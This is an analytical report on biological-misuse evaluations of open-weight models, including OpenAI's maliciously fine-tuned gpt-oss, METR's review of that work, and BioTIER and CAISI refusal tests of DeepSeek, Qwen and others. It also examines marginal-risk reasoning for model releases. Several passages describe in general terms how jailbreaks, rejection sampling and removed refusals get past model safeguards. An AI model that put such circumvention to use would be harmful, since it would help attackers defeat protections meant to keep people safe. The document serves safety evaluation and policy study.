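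Troubleshooting questions usually look harmless, so someone may also be able to put them to a better hosted model and use the modified gpt-oss only for questions that the hosted model refuses. Suppose a project has 60 harmless questions and 40 dangerous ones. The hosted model answers 30 of the harmless questions correctly and refuses all the dangerous ones, while the open model answers 24 of the harmless questions and 18 of the dangerous ones correctly. The hosted model scores 30 alone and the open model 42, but using both this way gives 48. If a helpful-only version of the hosted model, which doesn't refuse, would also answer 20 of the dangerous questions correctly, it would score 50, only slightly more than the combination.

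One recommendation that OpenAI declined was to estimate how far an open model could fill such gaps. OpenAI replied that its hosted models already answered nearly all the harmless proxy questions, so the calculation would reveal little about real malicious tasks. That objection is fair, but if hosted models can answer those questions, a user could get help from them with the harmless part of the work, which makes a low troubleshooting score for gpt-oss less reassuring. However, real projects do not divide so neatly into harmless and dangerous questions, and a hosted service might notice a suspicious pattern among the harmless ones.

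### Was o3 below High capability?

OpenAI reported in the system card for o3 and o4-mini that its Safety Advisory Group had decided o3 did not reach High capability in biology, hacking or self-improvement.

METR points out that o3 had beaten the expert scores on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests for errors in published protocols, so that test seemed to METR especially important in deciding whether a model would count as High. METR's three include the tacit knowledge test, where o3 beat the expert at the 80th percentile but not the higher score set by the experts' most common answers.

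Even on ProtocolQA, OpenAI originally reported that o3, with a browser and without refusals, scored 43%, only one point above the median expert and well below the second human figure of 54%. After OpenAI did more to stop models looking up the answers, o3's score fell below the median expert's as well. TroubleshootingBench, the test based on unpublished protocols, further supported the rating, as o3 again scored below the experts' threshold.

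On 17 July 2025, OpenAI announced that it would treat ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and chemistry. Transformer reported in *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* that OpenAI had not done this for any previous launch. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that Agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was taking a precautionary approach. It said its previous models were "already on the cusp" of High and that several small improvements could together take a model over the threshold.

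On the four tests that OpenAI used for all three models, o3, the modified gpt-oss and ChatGPT Agent had the same pattern of results:

| Test and human score | o3 | Modified gpt-oss | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions (about 20% for experts) | Above | Above | Above |
| Older virology test (40% on average) | Above | Above | Above |
| Tacit knowledge (63% for an expert at the 80th percentile) | Above | Above | Above |
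| ProtocolQA (42% for the median expert) | Below | Below | Below |
| OpenAI's decision | Below High | Below High | Treated as High |

The number of tests on which each model beat experts therefore cannot explain why OpenAI treated Agent differently, but OpenAI had other evidence. Agent scored higher than o3 on ProtocolQA, and SecureBio thought its research skills would be particularly useful to a malicious actor. OpenAI also asked seven outside experts to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version of Agent. They saw potential for significant uplift, especially for graduate students and researchers moving between fields, but also found errors that could set back someone with some experience by months and cost thousands of dollars.

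The three decisions rank the models consistently, with Agent above o3 and gpt-oss slightly below o3. But they leave very little room for error, because if o3 was on the cusp of High, a model that performs about as well is also close to High.

OpenAI was similarly cautious with gpt-5-thinking, a hosted model released in the same month as gpt-oss. It treated the model as High although the model remained "on the cusp" and scored below both human figures on ProtocolQA. It did so mainly to prepare for later updates that might be more capable.

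OpenAI could treat Agent and gpt-5-thinking as High and still release them with added safeguards, but treating gpt-oss as High would probably have meant not publishing the weights. In *Risky Business*, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision to treat Agent as High, saying that precaution in the absence of definitive evidence was essential. That argument is stronger for gpt-oss, because OpenAI could not recall the weights after publishing them.

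The rating of o3 may also not apply to a downloadable model. OpenAI considers available safeguards when it rates models. If its filters and account bans influenced o3's rating, that part of the reasoning does not apply to gpt-oss. These safeguards may have had no influence, since OpenAI defines High by what a model can do, but this is unclear from the published documents.

### Was the modified gpt-oss weaker than o3?

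This premise has the best support. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss extra biology training and compared it with a version of o3 that had its refusals removed but received no such training. This difference favoured gpt-oss, but it still did worse on most of OpenAI's own tests.

Results outside biology support the same conclusion. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-oss-120b got 17% right and o3 got 49%. On questions about public figures, gpt-oss gave a false answer 49% of the time, compared with 33% for o3. Neither model had a browser, which an attacker could use to make up some of the difference. But a model that often invents facts would be a poor guide for a novice who cannot tell when it is wrong. Wallace and colleagues note that their biology scores do not capture this kind of unreliability.

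However, the two models scored about the same on SecureBio's four benchmarks. "No better than o3" is therefore a reasonable summary, but "clearly below o3" is true only of some of the tests and of SecureBio's broader assessment. This distinction would matter little if o3 were far below the High threshold.

### What did the outside reviewers check?

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method before the release. The reviewers saw an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and could question the researchers for an hour. The results they saw at that stage came from a maliciously fine-tuned version of o4-mini, not from gpt-oss. OpenAI then ran the gpt-oss experiments with some of the reviewers' suggestions in mind.

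METR's review was deliberately narrow. OpenAI asked METR to recommend ways to draw out dangerous abilities, or additional tests, that were relevant to catastrophic risk and practical within the 14 working days. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or decide whether OpenAI should publish the weights. Its involvement is evidence that the method received serious criticism, but METR did not confirm OpenAI's conclusion.

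OpenAI reports that the reviewers made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they labelled high urgency. The three high-urgency recommendations it declined were the two about repeated attempts and combining models, and one to drop ProtocolQA from the assessment.

METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations and considered six of them urgent. These figures do not quite match OpenAI's, which would require six urgent recommendations from the other reviewers, who made only five in total. Perhaps two reviewers made the same suggestion and labeled it differently.

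There is also a small disagreement about how many of METR's recommendations OpenAI adopted. METR says that OpenAI reported adopting 9 of the 17, but the figures in METR's own table add up to 8:

| Type of recommendation | Made by METR | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |

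The likeliest explanation is METR's request for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI lists this as done, while METR considers it only partly addressed.

The review improved the study. OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated models' performance and reran all the models on it. It also added practice in finding faults in protocols, created TroubleshootingBench, updated an old virology test, and separated failures caused by refusals from those caused by a lack of ability. METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of its urgent recommendations. However, OpenAI adopted only two of METR's six suggestions for additional tests, so the review improved OpenAI's existing tests more than it widened their coverage.

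METR's nondisclosure agreement required OpenAI's approval before METR could publish its account. METR says this did not change its conclusions but led to one material edit. METR had originally compared the published paper with an earlier draft to explain how OpenAI had responded to its request for clear criteria. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because OpenAI considers the contents of drafts confidential. Readers therefore cannot tell what OpenAI changed about the criteria, the subject where METR was least satisfied.

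### The thresholds that OpenAI did not publish

METR asked OpenAI what results would lead it to classify a model as High, including which expert scores the model would have to beat, and why it had chosen those criteria. OpenAI answered by describing a holistic process. METR asked again after reading the published paper, and OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. OpenAI did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

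Pre-registration means writing down in advance how to judge a result, so that a developer cannot raise the threshold for concern after seeing a worrying score. Outsiders can rely on it only if someone independent can check what the developer wrote and when. OpenAI's statement is some reassurance that its staff did not set the standard after seeing the results, but outsiders cannot verify it from what OpenAI has published.

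The choice of rule could easily determine the result. If a model had to beat the human scores on all four tests in the table above, o3, the modified gpt-oss and ChatGPT Agent would all be below High. If three out of four were enough, they would all be High. Neither rule would produce OpenAI's decisions, so its criteria must include something else.

OpenAI published one figure of this kind, the indicative threshold for TroubleshootingBench. But it created that test in response to the review, so it could not have set the threshold until late in the process. METR acknowledges that new tests make pre-registration harder. Ideally, it says, developers would publish fixed thresholds and not revise them for each release. As a compromise, it suggests sharing updated thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests.

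OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows for judgement based on all the evidence, including how reliable each test is, and the faulty version of ProtocolQA shows why a company might not want a single score to decide a model's classification. But pre-registered thresholds restrain a developer only if it explains when its judgement can override them. With ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI used its judgement to err on the side of caution when the evidence was uncertain. Without seeing the thresholds, readers can't tell whether it also used its judgement to classify gpt-oss as below High when the scores alone would have put it at High. METR hoped that OpenAI would open its thresholds to outside scrutiny in future.

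### How much credit does OpenAI deserve?

Outside observers mostly praised the testing. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that testing a fine-tuned version should be mandatory for open models, and that OpenAI was at least trying to take the problem seriously. He quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who praised the company for training the model further, getting useful outside feedback and publishing which recommendations it had rejected. David Manheim, who opposes publishing the weights of the most advanced models, thought OpenAI had acted "as responsibly as possible", but called this a very low bar.

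Adler also said that OpenAI had not kept an earlier commitment to test all its frontier models this rigorously, and that it quietly removed the commitment a few weeks after he pointed this out.

Most of the objections to the study rest on information that OpenAI published or allowed METR to publish. Wallace and colleagues listed the limits of their training, and OpenAI printed its reasons for rejecting advice. Meta had disclosed much less about its Llama 3.1 study. OpenAI's test was also a clear improvement because it measured something much closer to what an attacker would have after downloading the weights.

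It still did not rule out High capability with much confidence. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was mostly satisfied with the biology evaluations and thought the release made the world safer on balance, but saw about a 25% chance that people would later judge gpt-oss to have been High under OpenAI's own framework. That is one person's estimate, but such doubt is reasonable when the argument has several uncertain steps. If each of the four premises had an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be about 66%. The chance that gpt-oss was below High would be greater than that, because a premise could be false without gpt-oss being High.

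Wallace and colleagues hoped that other developers would use their approach as guidance. Meta's 2026 framework includes a similar test, but Meta did not report one for Muse Glimmer.

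## What did outside testers find in DeepSeek and Qwen models?

OpenAI released gpt-oss partly because people could already download models nearly as good at biology. It compared gpt-oss with three Chinese models, DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. Most of the published evidence on how such models handle dangerous biology comes from outside the companies that make them. The testers are governments, nonprofits, and rival developers that needed models to compare with their own.

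### What DeepSeek and Alibaba published

As far as Ho and Berg knew in June 2025, neither company had said whether it tested for biological risk, so people who downloaded R1 or Qwen3 had no assessment from the developer.

DeepSeek has since published a model card for V4, its 2026 model, that describes where the training data came from and how the company tries to keep out personal information such as credit card numbers. According to an unsigned online analysis, *DeepSeek V4*, the accompanying technical report does not discuss safety. This is a weak source, but if it is correct, the report on DeepSeek's most capable model does not describe any biological testing.

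Alibaba has published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. The news article *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* calls this a strategic shift for the company. The most detailed biology results for the model come from Reflection, a competitor that tested it for comparison with its own model, Beam.

### The comparisons in the gpt-oss study

Wallace and colleagues ran OpenAI's four biology tests on Qwen3 Thinking, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek's May 2025 update, R1-0528. They compared the results with those of the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss.

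| Test | Modified gpt-oss compared with the open-weight rivals |
|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Ahead of all three by a statistically significant margin |

On the long-form questions, OpenAI reported that the rival models also seemed able to put together information on all five stages the test covers. So by OpenAI's own measurements, people could already download a DeepSeek or Qwen model that did about as well as the modified gpt-oss on these questions.

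TroubleshootingBench is the exception, because the released version of gpt-oss also beat the rivals on it, so the extra training does not explain the lead. A web browser probably doesn't explain much of it either, because the protocols are not online. This test is probably also the most like real laboratory work, so it is the study's best evidence that gpt-oss added something new.

SecureBio, which ran four further benchmarks for the study, compared gpt-oss only with R1-0528 because Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out after it finished its analysis. On average, the modified gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528 with browsing. On a test of 100 questions, a score near 40% has a standard error of about 5 points, so a gap of this size on any one test could easily be due to chance. An average over four tests is more reliable, but the lead is still small.

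The test conditions were also uneven, because Wallace and colleagues gave the rival models none of the extra training that gpt-oss had received and, on OpenAI's own tests, ran them without a browser. To get answers to the long-form questions, they used jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) and rejection sampling (asking repeatedly and discarding the refusals). Answers obtained this way may be worse than those from a model that has learned to comply.

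Giving only one model further training and a browser could change which one scores higher. Suppose, using invented numbers, that gpt-oss scores 40% on a test and R1 scores 42%, both as released and without a browser. Further training and a browser then raise gpt-oss to 50%. Comparing that with R1's 42% puts gpt-oss eight points ahead, although R1 led when neither model had these additions. If R1 had also gained ten points from them, it would have scored 52%.

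Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated the worst that the other models could do. The fairest comparison available used the released gpt-oss without a browser, and at least one other open-weight model scored at or near its level on most of the tests. To estimate how much an open model might gain from a browser, they also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a hosted research tool that they believed was R1 with browsing added.

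This unevenness exaggerates gpt-oss's lead, which makes OpenAI's conclusion that the model was not far ahead more convincing. But it also makes the R1 and Qwen3 scores a poor guide to how dangerous someone could make those models. The scores are closer to what a user would get from the models as downloaded, with some effort to get past refusals, than to a worst case.

### How often do the models refuse?

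Several outside tests measured whether models refused harmful requests, not how capable they were. The earliest of these from a government was an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, published in September 2025 by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It was not specifically about biology. According to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*, the most secure DeepSeek model responded to 94% of malicious prompts when testers used jailbreaks, compared with 8% for US models. This suggests that DeepSeek's refusals were easy to get around, but it does not measure what the model knew about biology.

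SecureBio built a more specific test, BioTIER, which has 542 prompts. Fifteen specialists with doctorate-level expertise wrote them by hand and approved them by consensus over three rounds. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the organisation sorts the prompts into three sets:

- 249 prompts ask for the most dangerous information, which a model should refuse to give anyone.
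- 149 prompts concern legitimate research that someone could misuse. A model should refuse the general public but could help verified researchers.
- 144 prompts are harmless, though some are close to dangerous topics, and a model should answer them all.

The third set matters because a model could get a perfect score on the first two by refusing everything.

SecureBio ran the test on 52 models from ten developers. The least cautious model refused under 10% of the dangerous prompts, and the most cautious refused almost all. Every open-weight model refused fewer than half. The accompanying paper, *BioTIER* (2026), places DeepSeek-V3.1 among the models that answered nearly every harmless question but refused relatively few dangerous ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 models, OpenAI's GPT-4 models and Meta's Llama 3.3 were in the same group, so this permissiveness was not limited to Chinese developers.

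Reflection later ran BioTIER on newer open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, V4 Flash and V4.1 Flash, and Qwen 3.8 Max. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, none of those four refused more than 35.9% of the 398 prompts that models should refuse. Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1%, Beam 64.6% and gpt-oss-120b 61.3%. All the models answered at least 97% of the harmless prompts, so the higher refusal rates had little effect on ordinary users.

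The 61.3% refusal rate for gpt-oss seems to conflict with SecureBio's finding that no open model refused half of the dangerous prompts, since gpt-oss was almost a year old by then. SecureBio may not have included it, or the two organisations may have run or graded the test differently. Reflection used a jury of three models to identify refusals, and all three were also among the models it tested. Refusals are fairly easy to recognise, so this probably did not change the ranking much, but differences of a few percentage points are too small to rely on.

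CAISI published its own biology refusal test in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026), which evaluated another Chinese open-weight model. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, but much more often than the US models.

Part of that gap comes from differences in how people use the models. CAISI tested the US models with their companies' filters switched on, because that is how the public gets them. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers without adding filters, as someone who downloaded them probably would. This compares the products fairly, but it doesn't show how well each company trained its model to refuse.

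Neither BioTIER nor CAISI's test checks whether the answers are correct. BioTIER counts any substantive answer as a failure to refuse, even a wrong one. CAISI also measured how much relevant detail the answers contained, and found that jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. So a model can comply with nearly every dangerous request and still be of little use to an attacker.

CAISI warned that refusal results for open-weight models give only a lower bound on how easily people could misuse them. The results are still useful for judging the risk from people who can write a prompt but cannot retrain a model. These people can more easily misuse an unmodified model that answers two-thirds of dangerous questions than one that answers a quarter.

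### How much biology do the models know?

Ho and Berg wrote that RAND's studies had together covered more than 30 language models by June 2025. But they noted that outside testers ran these comparisons less often than developers ran their own tests, and did not always name the models.

In 2026, SecureBio made such comparisons more regular by launching a public dashboard of its results on models from nine companies over more than three years. The dashboard uses the same settings for every model, which avoids the main problem with the gpt-oss comparison. It also combines the scores into a Bio Capabilities Index, using the method Epoch AI developed for its index of general ability. SecureBio's main findings were that leading models had overtaken human experts on its tests and that scores were still rising.

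For the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection ran 13 open-weight models, including the newest from DeepSeek and Qwen, on four of SecureBio's benchmarks, three times each, with the highest reasoning setting and no tools. In three of the benchmarks, each question lists four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Even four statements allow 15 possible selections, so guessing would rarely work. The fourth benchmark, World-class Biology, requires written answers.

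For each test, the table shows results for one of the three DeepSeek models. For comparison, the last column shows results for a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a hosted model that SecureBio tested in April 2026 with OpenAI's biology filters turned off.

| Test | Expert score | DeepSeek | Qwen 3.8 Max | Best open-weight model | GPT-5.5, pre-release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT (molecular biology) | 33% | 47.7% (V4 Flash) | 59% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 56.2% |
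| VCT (virology), text only | 21.1% | 52% (V4 Pro) | Below 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | 52.0% on the full test, with images |
| HPCT (human pathogens) | 31% | 60% (V4.1 Flash) | 60% | 61% (Beam) | 64.7% |
| World-class Biology | 14% | 38.2% (V4 Pro) | 43.4% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 53.2% |

Every DeepSeek and Qwen score in the table is well above the expert score, so none of these tests can rule out a dangerous level of knowledge in these models. The expert scores are only a rough guide, because on most of the tests each expert answered a selection of questions in their own field, while the models answered all of them. Qwen scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5 on molecular biology but about ten points lower on World-class Biology. Small gaps in the last column mean little because Reflection and SecureBio ran the tests separately.

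Refusals hardly affected World-class Biology, where only one of the 13 models declined more than 4.9% of the questions. On the other three tests, Reflection marked refusals as wrong without counting them separately, so the scores could slightly understate a model's knowledge. The lack of a browser probably matters more, since browsing had raised biology scores in OpenAI's tests and an attacker could give DeepSeek V4 a browser too.

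Reflection also gave the models a DNA-design task that required software tools. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed every attempt. But the task had only ten target sequences, and a computer program checked the designs, so nobody knows whether they would have worked in a laboratory. Reflection's trial with human participants compared Beam with Kimi K3, so it provided no direct evidence about DeepSeek or Qwen.

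A sceptic could point out that Reflection benefited if its rivals did well, because strong rivals make Beam look like a smaller addition to the risk. But its figures for Kimi K3 are close to those that Meta published with Muse Glimmer:

| Kimi K3's score | Meta | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| MBCT | 58.9% | 59.3% |
| VCT | 48.0% | 50.5% |
| HPCT | 59.6% | 60% |

Two companies with different models to release got almost the same results, which is good evidence that neither distorted the scores much.

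Meta has also compared its own releases with Qwen models. Before Muse Glimmer, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compared Meta's Code World Model with Qwen3-Coder, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick. Meta used public benchmarks and private tests, some covering skills with both peaceful and harmful uses and others covering work that leads more directly to harmful agents. It concluded that its model consistently did no better than the others, so publishing it was unlikely to add to the risk of a catastrophe. That conclusion depends on how capable the other three models already were.

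### How far behind is DeepSeek?

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. It used nine benchmarks in software engineering, hacking, mathematics, abstract reasoning and natural sciences. The science benchmarks include some biology, but CAISI reported no test of biological misuse. CAISI (2026) judged V4 to be the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated and about eight months behind the leading US models.

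To combine benchmarks into one figure, CAISI treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model succeeds is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

which is 50% when ability and difficulty are equal. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and converts the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. On a task where V4's odds are even, GPT-5.5's would therefore be about 14 to 1.

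DeepSeek's own figures made V4 look better than CAISI's did. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 was roughly level with US models released about two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, which included private tests, it was level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results. The difference is a good reason to want outside tests of ability as well as safety, since developers have an interest in high ability scores and low risk scores.

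GPT-5 is an important comparison for biology because OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High capability in that domain. If V4 is about as capable in biology as it is in general, then by 2026 people could download a model about as capable in biology as one OpenAI had treated as High. CAISI did not test this, but Reflection's scores make it plausible.

SecureBio estimates that open-weight models are only about four months behind closed ones. The two estimates are hard to compare because CAISI measured the gap between Chinese and US models, while SecureBio measured the gap between open and closed models from any country. Both imply that within a year, downloadable models will probably be able to do what hosted models can do today.

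### What can other researchers check?

| Tester | DeepSeek and Qwen models | What it measured | Refusals | What it published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | R1-0528, Qwen3 Thinking | Ability | Bypassed with jailbreaks where needed | Method and scores |
| SecureBio, with BioTIER | DeepSeek-V3.1 among 52 models | Refusal | In place | Method and scores, with prompts on request for developers and verified researchers |
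| CAISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | Refusal and level of detail | In place | Results and a brief description of a private test |
| Reflection | V4 Pro, V4 Flash, V4.1 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Max | Both | In place | Detailed method and scores |

OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to be more dangerous, but none of these testers reported doing the same with a DeepSeek or Qwen model. CAISI says it did not test versions with the refusals removed. Any of the testers could have modified the models in these ways without the developer's permission, because they had the weights. The closest thing to a worst-case estimate for these models is therefore still the scores from the models as released.

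The results also depend heavily on one organisation, SecureBio, which wrote BioTIER and the four knowledge benchmarks in Reflection's comparison. Three of those four also appear on Meta's card for Muse Glimmer. If SecureBio's questions overstate how useful a model would be to an attacker, all these testers' results are wrong in the same direction. Agreement between Meta and Reflection shows that both ran the tests properly, but not that the tests measure the right thing.

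Three of the benchmarks are private, according to *2025 in Review*, an account of SecureBio's work by two of its staff, Mueller and Donoughe (2026). Keeping the questions secret protects the tests but makes them hard for outside biologists to check. Mueller and Donoughe regard it as an open question how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk.

### Testing after the weights are public

CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 on its own servers from the public files. This is an advantage of testing open-weight models, because outsiders often have to wait for a company's permission to test a hosted model before its release, and the company can change the model or its filters afterwards. When SecureBio repeated BioTIER on four hosted models about three months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost 30% more often because Google had added a filter to its service, while GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20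 refused less often. A downloaded copy of DeepSeek V4 will keep refusing the same questions unless its user changes it.

For the same reason, a bad result comes too late to change the release. DeepSeek could add filters to its own service or train its next model differently, but neither would affect people who already have V4. SecureBio has given several leading developers lists of dangerous topics to filter out of training data, but these lists can help only with models the developers have yet to train.

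Tests after release can still give other developers a baseline, and Reflection and Meta both used DeepSeek or Qwen models this way. Testers can also use the results to warn the public and governments about what people can already download. Mueller and Donoughe report that speakers at a congressional hearing on AI and biology referred to the VCT throughout, and that SecureBio has briefed officials who work on export controls. Policymakers cannot withdraw a released model, but they can decide how much to spend on other defences, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA.

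A former US official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months because leaders at the Commerce Department could not decide what to do with them. The GLM-5.2 assessment came out faster. NIST (2026) released it on 17 July 2026, a month after the model's weights became available to download on 16 June.

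Outside testers had more chance to influence Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3, because the company launched the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, tested the model and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers hacking but not biology. Results from a biology test in the same period could have reached Moonshot while it could still withhold the weights, although the decision would have remained the company's.

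## Is it enough that a new model adds little to what is already public?

OpenAI and Meta compared their models with Chinese ones because a release seems to do little harm if people can already download something just as good. Researchers first used this marginal-risk argument to judge claims about open models in general, and companies later used it to justify publishing particular models.

### How the argument entered policy

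An early policy brief by Bommasani, Kapoor and others advised people to judge the risks of open models "relative to (a) closed models or (b) pre-existing technologies", according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI. In February 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this advice into six steps:

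1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily new or improved defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. One study had shown that an open model could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that the same information is on the internet, and said the study was missing four of the steps, including evidence of marginal risk. They added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but doesn't show on its own that open models have increased the risk.

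Assessing marginal risk does not always favour openness. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws but considerable for fake sexual images, because people can train open models to depict a specific person. They also warned that their framework was not enough by itself to decide whether to release a model, because it does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover risks that nobody has foreseen.

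NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, adopted this approach in its report of 30 July 2024. Most public comments on the question had supported it, including comments from Meta and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

 

NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater with open weights than without them, greater than the risk from search engines or much smaller AI models, and additional to the risk from models already released. The agency recommended monitoring open models without restricting them. It also acknowledged that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so they might find evidence that would justify withholding a model only after its release.

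A week earlier, Meta had published Llama 3.1 on the grounds that it was unlikely to increase "ecosystem risk". Kapoor and colleagues had used the same idea to argue that missing evidence could not show that open models were dangerous. But Meta needed to show that Llama 3.1 was not dangerous, and missing evidence cannot show that either.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI used the term "differential harm" for the change a release makes to what attackers can already do. They gave it more weight for gpt-oss than OpenAI had for earlier models, because the company could do little to intervene after the release. That makes sense to the extent that the release is the developer's one chance to affect what happens. But the same limit makes any mistake permanent, which is a reason to give more weight to absolute risk as well.

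### When an equal model is already public

If an attacker can download an equally useful older model, withholding a new one barely hinders the attacker, because the older one will remain available. Hospitals, small companies and researchers still lose whatever benefits the new model would have brought them. NTIA also argued that ignoring marginal risk could be unfair, because a government might then restrict open models more severely than other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits.

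This is a good argument only if the two models are equally useful to an attacker, and equal test scores do not guarantee that. Wallace and colleagues note that models with similar scores might differ in how easy they are to run or retrain, and in how often they invent facts. The larger gpt-oss model needs only one data-centre chip, and many of its users could not run a rival that had the same biology score but needed eight.

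### Compared with what?

Suppose a test measures how much of a dangerous task people can complete, on a scale from 0 to 100. They score 20 with only the internet and 50 with the best open-weight model. With the best closed model, they score 30 if its safeguards work and 66 if they bypass the safeguards. With a new open-weight model, they score 54. Experts set the danger threshold at 70, and the developer withholds any model that adds more than 10 points.

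| Comparison | Score | What the new model adds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 20 | 34 points | Withhold |
| Best open-weight model | 50 | 4 points | Publish |
| Best closed model, safeguards working | 30 | 24 points | Withhold |
| Best closed model, safeguards bypassed | 66 | Nothing | Publish |
| Danger line | 70 | Still 16 points short | Publish |

The model is the same in every row, so a developer that chooses the comparison after seeing the scores can get either verdict.

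The two rows for the closed model differ only in whether its safeguards work. Kapoor and colleagues advise against assuming that a closed release is safe, because people do get round such safeguards. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI went to the other extreme by comparing gpt-oss with the helpful-only version of o3. They used that version as an upper limit on what an attacker could get from a hosted model by tricking it or by splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. Few attackers would get that much, so the comparison may understate how much gpt-oss added.

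Developers have also shifted from comparing new models with the internet towards comparing them with other models. In 2024, Meta compared teams using Llama 3 with teams that had only internet resources. In the invented example, that is the hardest comparison for a new model to pass. In 2026, Meta defended Muse Glimmer by comparing it with other open-weight models. Reflection likewise compared people using Beam with people using an open model. The newer comparison is more realistic, since an attacker in 2026 can download Kimi K3, but it is also much easier for a model to pass.

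A developer's choice of safeguards can also depend on what its rivals do. Under its 2025 framework, Meta chose safeguards partly by considering those "applied to existing models in the same class", so it could have taken into account weak protections on similar models from other developers. The 2026 version leaves this factor out.

### A baseline that moves during the decision

Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out too late for SecureBio to include in its part of the gpt-oss study. Alibaba released Qwen3 Thinking on 25 July 2025, eleven days before gpt-oss. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a measure of general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Qwen3 Thinking scores 145.8, DeepSeek's R1-0528 142.2 and gpt-oss-120b 140.8. The scores are uncertain by several points and are not specific to biology, but they suggest that the best alternative to gpt-oss improved while OpenAI was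 preparing the release.

In this case the change helped the argument for publishing. It usually will, because new models can raise the public baseline and old ones can't be recalled. In the invented example, a model that scores 62 would add 12 points today, so the developer would withhold it. If a rival developer then published a model that scored 60, the same model would add only 2 points and the developer could release it. There is some logic to this, because the release would make less difference by then. But a developer should at least publish the date of its comparison and repeat the comparison if a strong rival model appears.

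A comparison with a model that isn't public yet is harder to defend. Suppose the best public model scores 50, and two companies each have an unreleased model that scores 62. If each company expects the other to publish and includes the other's model in the baseline, both will conclude that they are adding nothing, yet together they will raise the public score to 62.

### Small steps

Suppose instead that the new model scoring 54 is released and each later release adds another 4 points. The best public score rises from 50 to 54, 58, 62, 66 and 70. The fifth release reaches the danger line, even though each developer can truthfully report a small advance over what was already public.

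Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of open releases could reach High capability "even without any clear step change improvements". They also expect that even small open models may eventually reach that level if progress continues at a similar pace.

Something similar has already happened with general ability. These open-weight models each scored higher than the one before on Epoch AI's index:

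| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | 142.2 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | July 2025 | 145.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 |

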